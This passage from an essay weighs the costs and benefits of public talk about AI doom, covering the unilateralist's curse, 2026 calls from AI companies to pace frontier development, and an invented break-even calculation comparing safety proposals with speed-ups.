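The curse applies much better to a secret than to a warning that millions of people have already read. One leak does all the harm a secret can do, so in the example with 20 people the expected harm is 64% of the maximum. If each additional speaker instead does a little harm, the expected harm is only 5% of what it would be if all 20 spoke, because on average one of them would speak by mistake. Doom talk is now so widespread that the second case is much closer to the truth.

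One person can still do something irreversible. A newcomer could publish an unknown way around a safeguard, or a campaigner could turn AI safety into the cause of a single political party. Amodei similarly complains that a few people damaged the issue for everyone else by speaking carelessly and sensationally.

By the same mathematics, a group can also end up saying too little. If a joint warning needs the signature of every large AI company, the most sceptical executive can block it. Even when nobody has a veto, deferring to the majority can silence people who turn out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues consider the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access to them presumably disapproved. They reply that it may be fairer to count the views of people outside the group too, and that we may remember brave leaks better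 than disastrous ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people on LessWrong tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

The public might well favour open talk of AI doom. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is hard to treat a risk as a global priority without discussing it, though agreeing that it should be one is not quite the same as wanting to hear more about it.

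### The companies join in

In 2026 some of the most prominent calls for caution came from people who build AI. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him.

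In November, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, so he is asking for far less than MIRI. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Vance had objected to earlier proposals in much the same way, so speaking more openly about the danger has not ended this criticism.

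These employees and executives work with the most powerful models and have their own reasons for concern, so not all of this can be credited to doom talk. Years of public warnings may have made it easier for them to speak, but a frightening new model could have had the same effect. Either way, alignment researchers can no longer keep the subject out of the news by staying quiet.

### A break-even sum

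To see how premise 5 might come out, suppose that a warning leads newcomers to write 1,000 proposals. All the figures here are invented. Each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, for example from 30% to 20%. The expected benefit is

1,000 × 0.000001 × 10 = 0.01 percentage points.

Now suppose that delaying powerful AI by a year would reduce the risk by 2 points, because researchers would have more time to prepare, and that bringing it forward by a year would add 2 points. The proposals' benefit then equals that of a delay of 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005 years, or about 1.8 days. If the proposals bring powerful AI forward by more than that, they do more harm than good.

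The answer changes enormously with the guesses. This table gives the speedup that would cancel the benefit of all 1,000 proposals.

| Chance that each proposal works | If a year's delay is worth 0.2 points | If a year's delay is worth 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 days | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 18 days | 1.8 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 months | 18 days |

All these guesses seem defensible, yet the largest result is about 1,000 times the smallest. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 proposals might speed up AI by either seven hours or a month. If the speed-up is seven hours, the proposals would do more good than harm in every case except the top right one, but if it is a month, they would do so only in the bottom left one.

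False comfort could also cancel the benefit. If each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of persuading a company to release an unsafe system, and the release would raise the risk by 10 points, the expected harm equals the expected good. We have no reliable way to tell whether the tiny chance of harm is larger than the tiny chance of benefit.

But the warning's effect on policy could easily matter more than all the proposals. If a year's delay is worth 2 points, a warning with a 1 in 200 chance of securing it is worth 0.01 points, as much as the 1,000 proposals together. A wait like Amodei's that delayed powerful AI by just 60 days would be worth about 0.33 points, 33 times as much.

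The policy effect could go the other way. A 1 in 200 chance that a clumsy warning provokes a backlash and leads governments to let companies build powerful AI a year sooner would raise the risk by the same 0.01 points. Some people also think that delay itself does harm, because some patients will die before advanced AI produces the medicines that could have saved them. If they are right that this harm outweighs the reduction in risk, a successful campaign for a halt would be a bad result, and a newcomer who accidentally sped up AI would have done some good.
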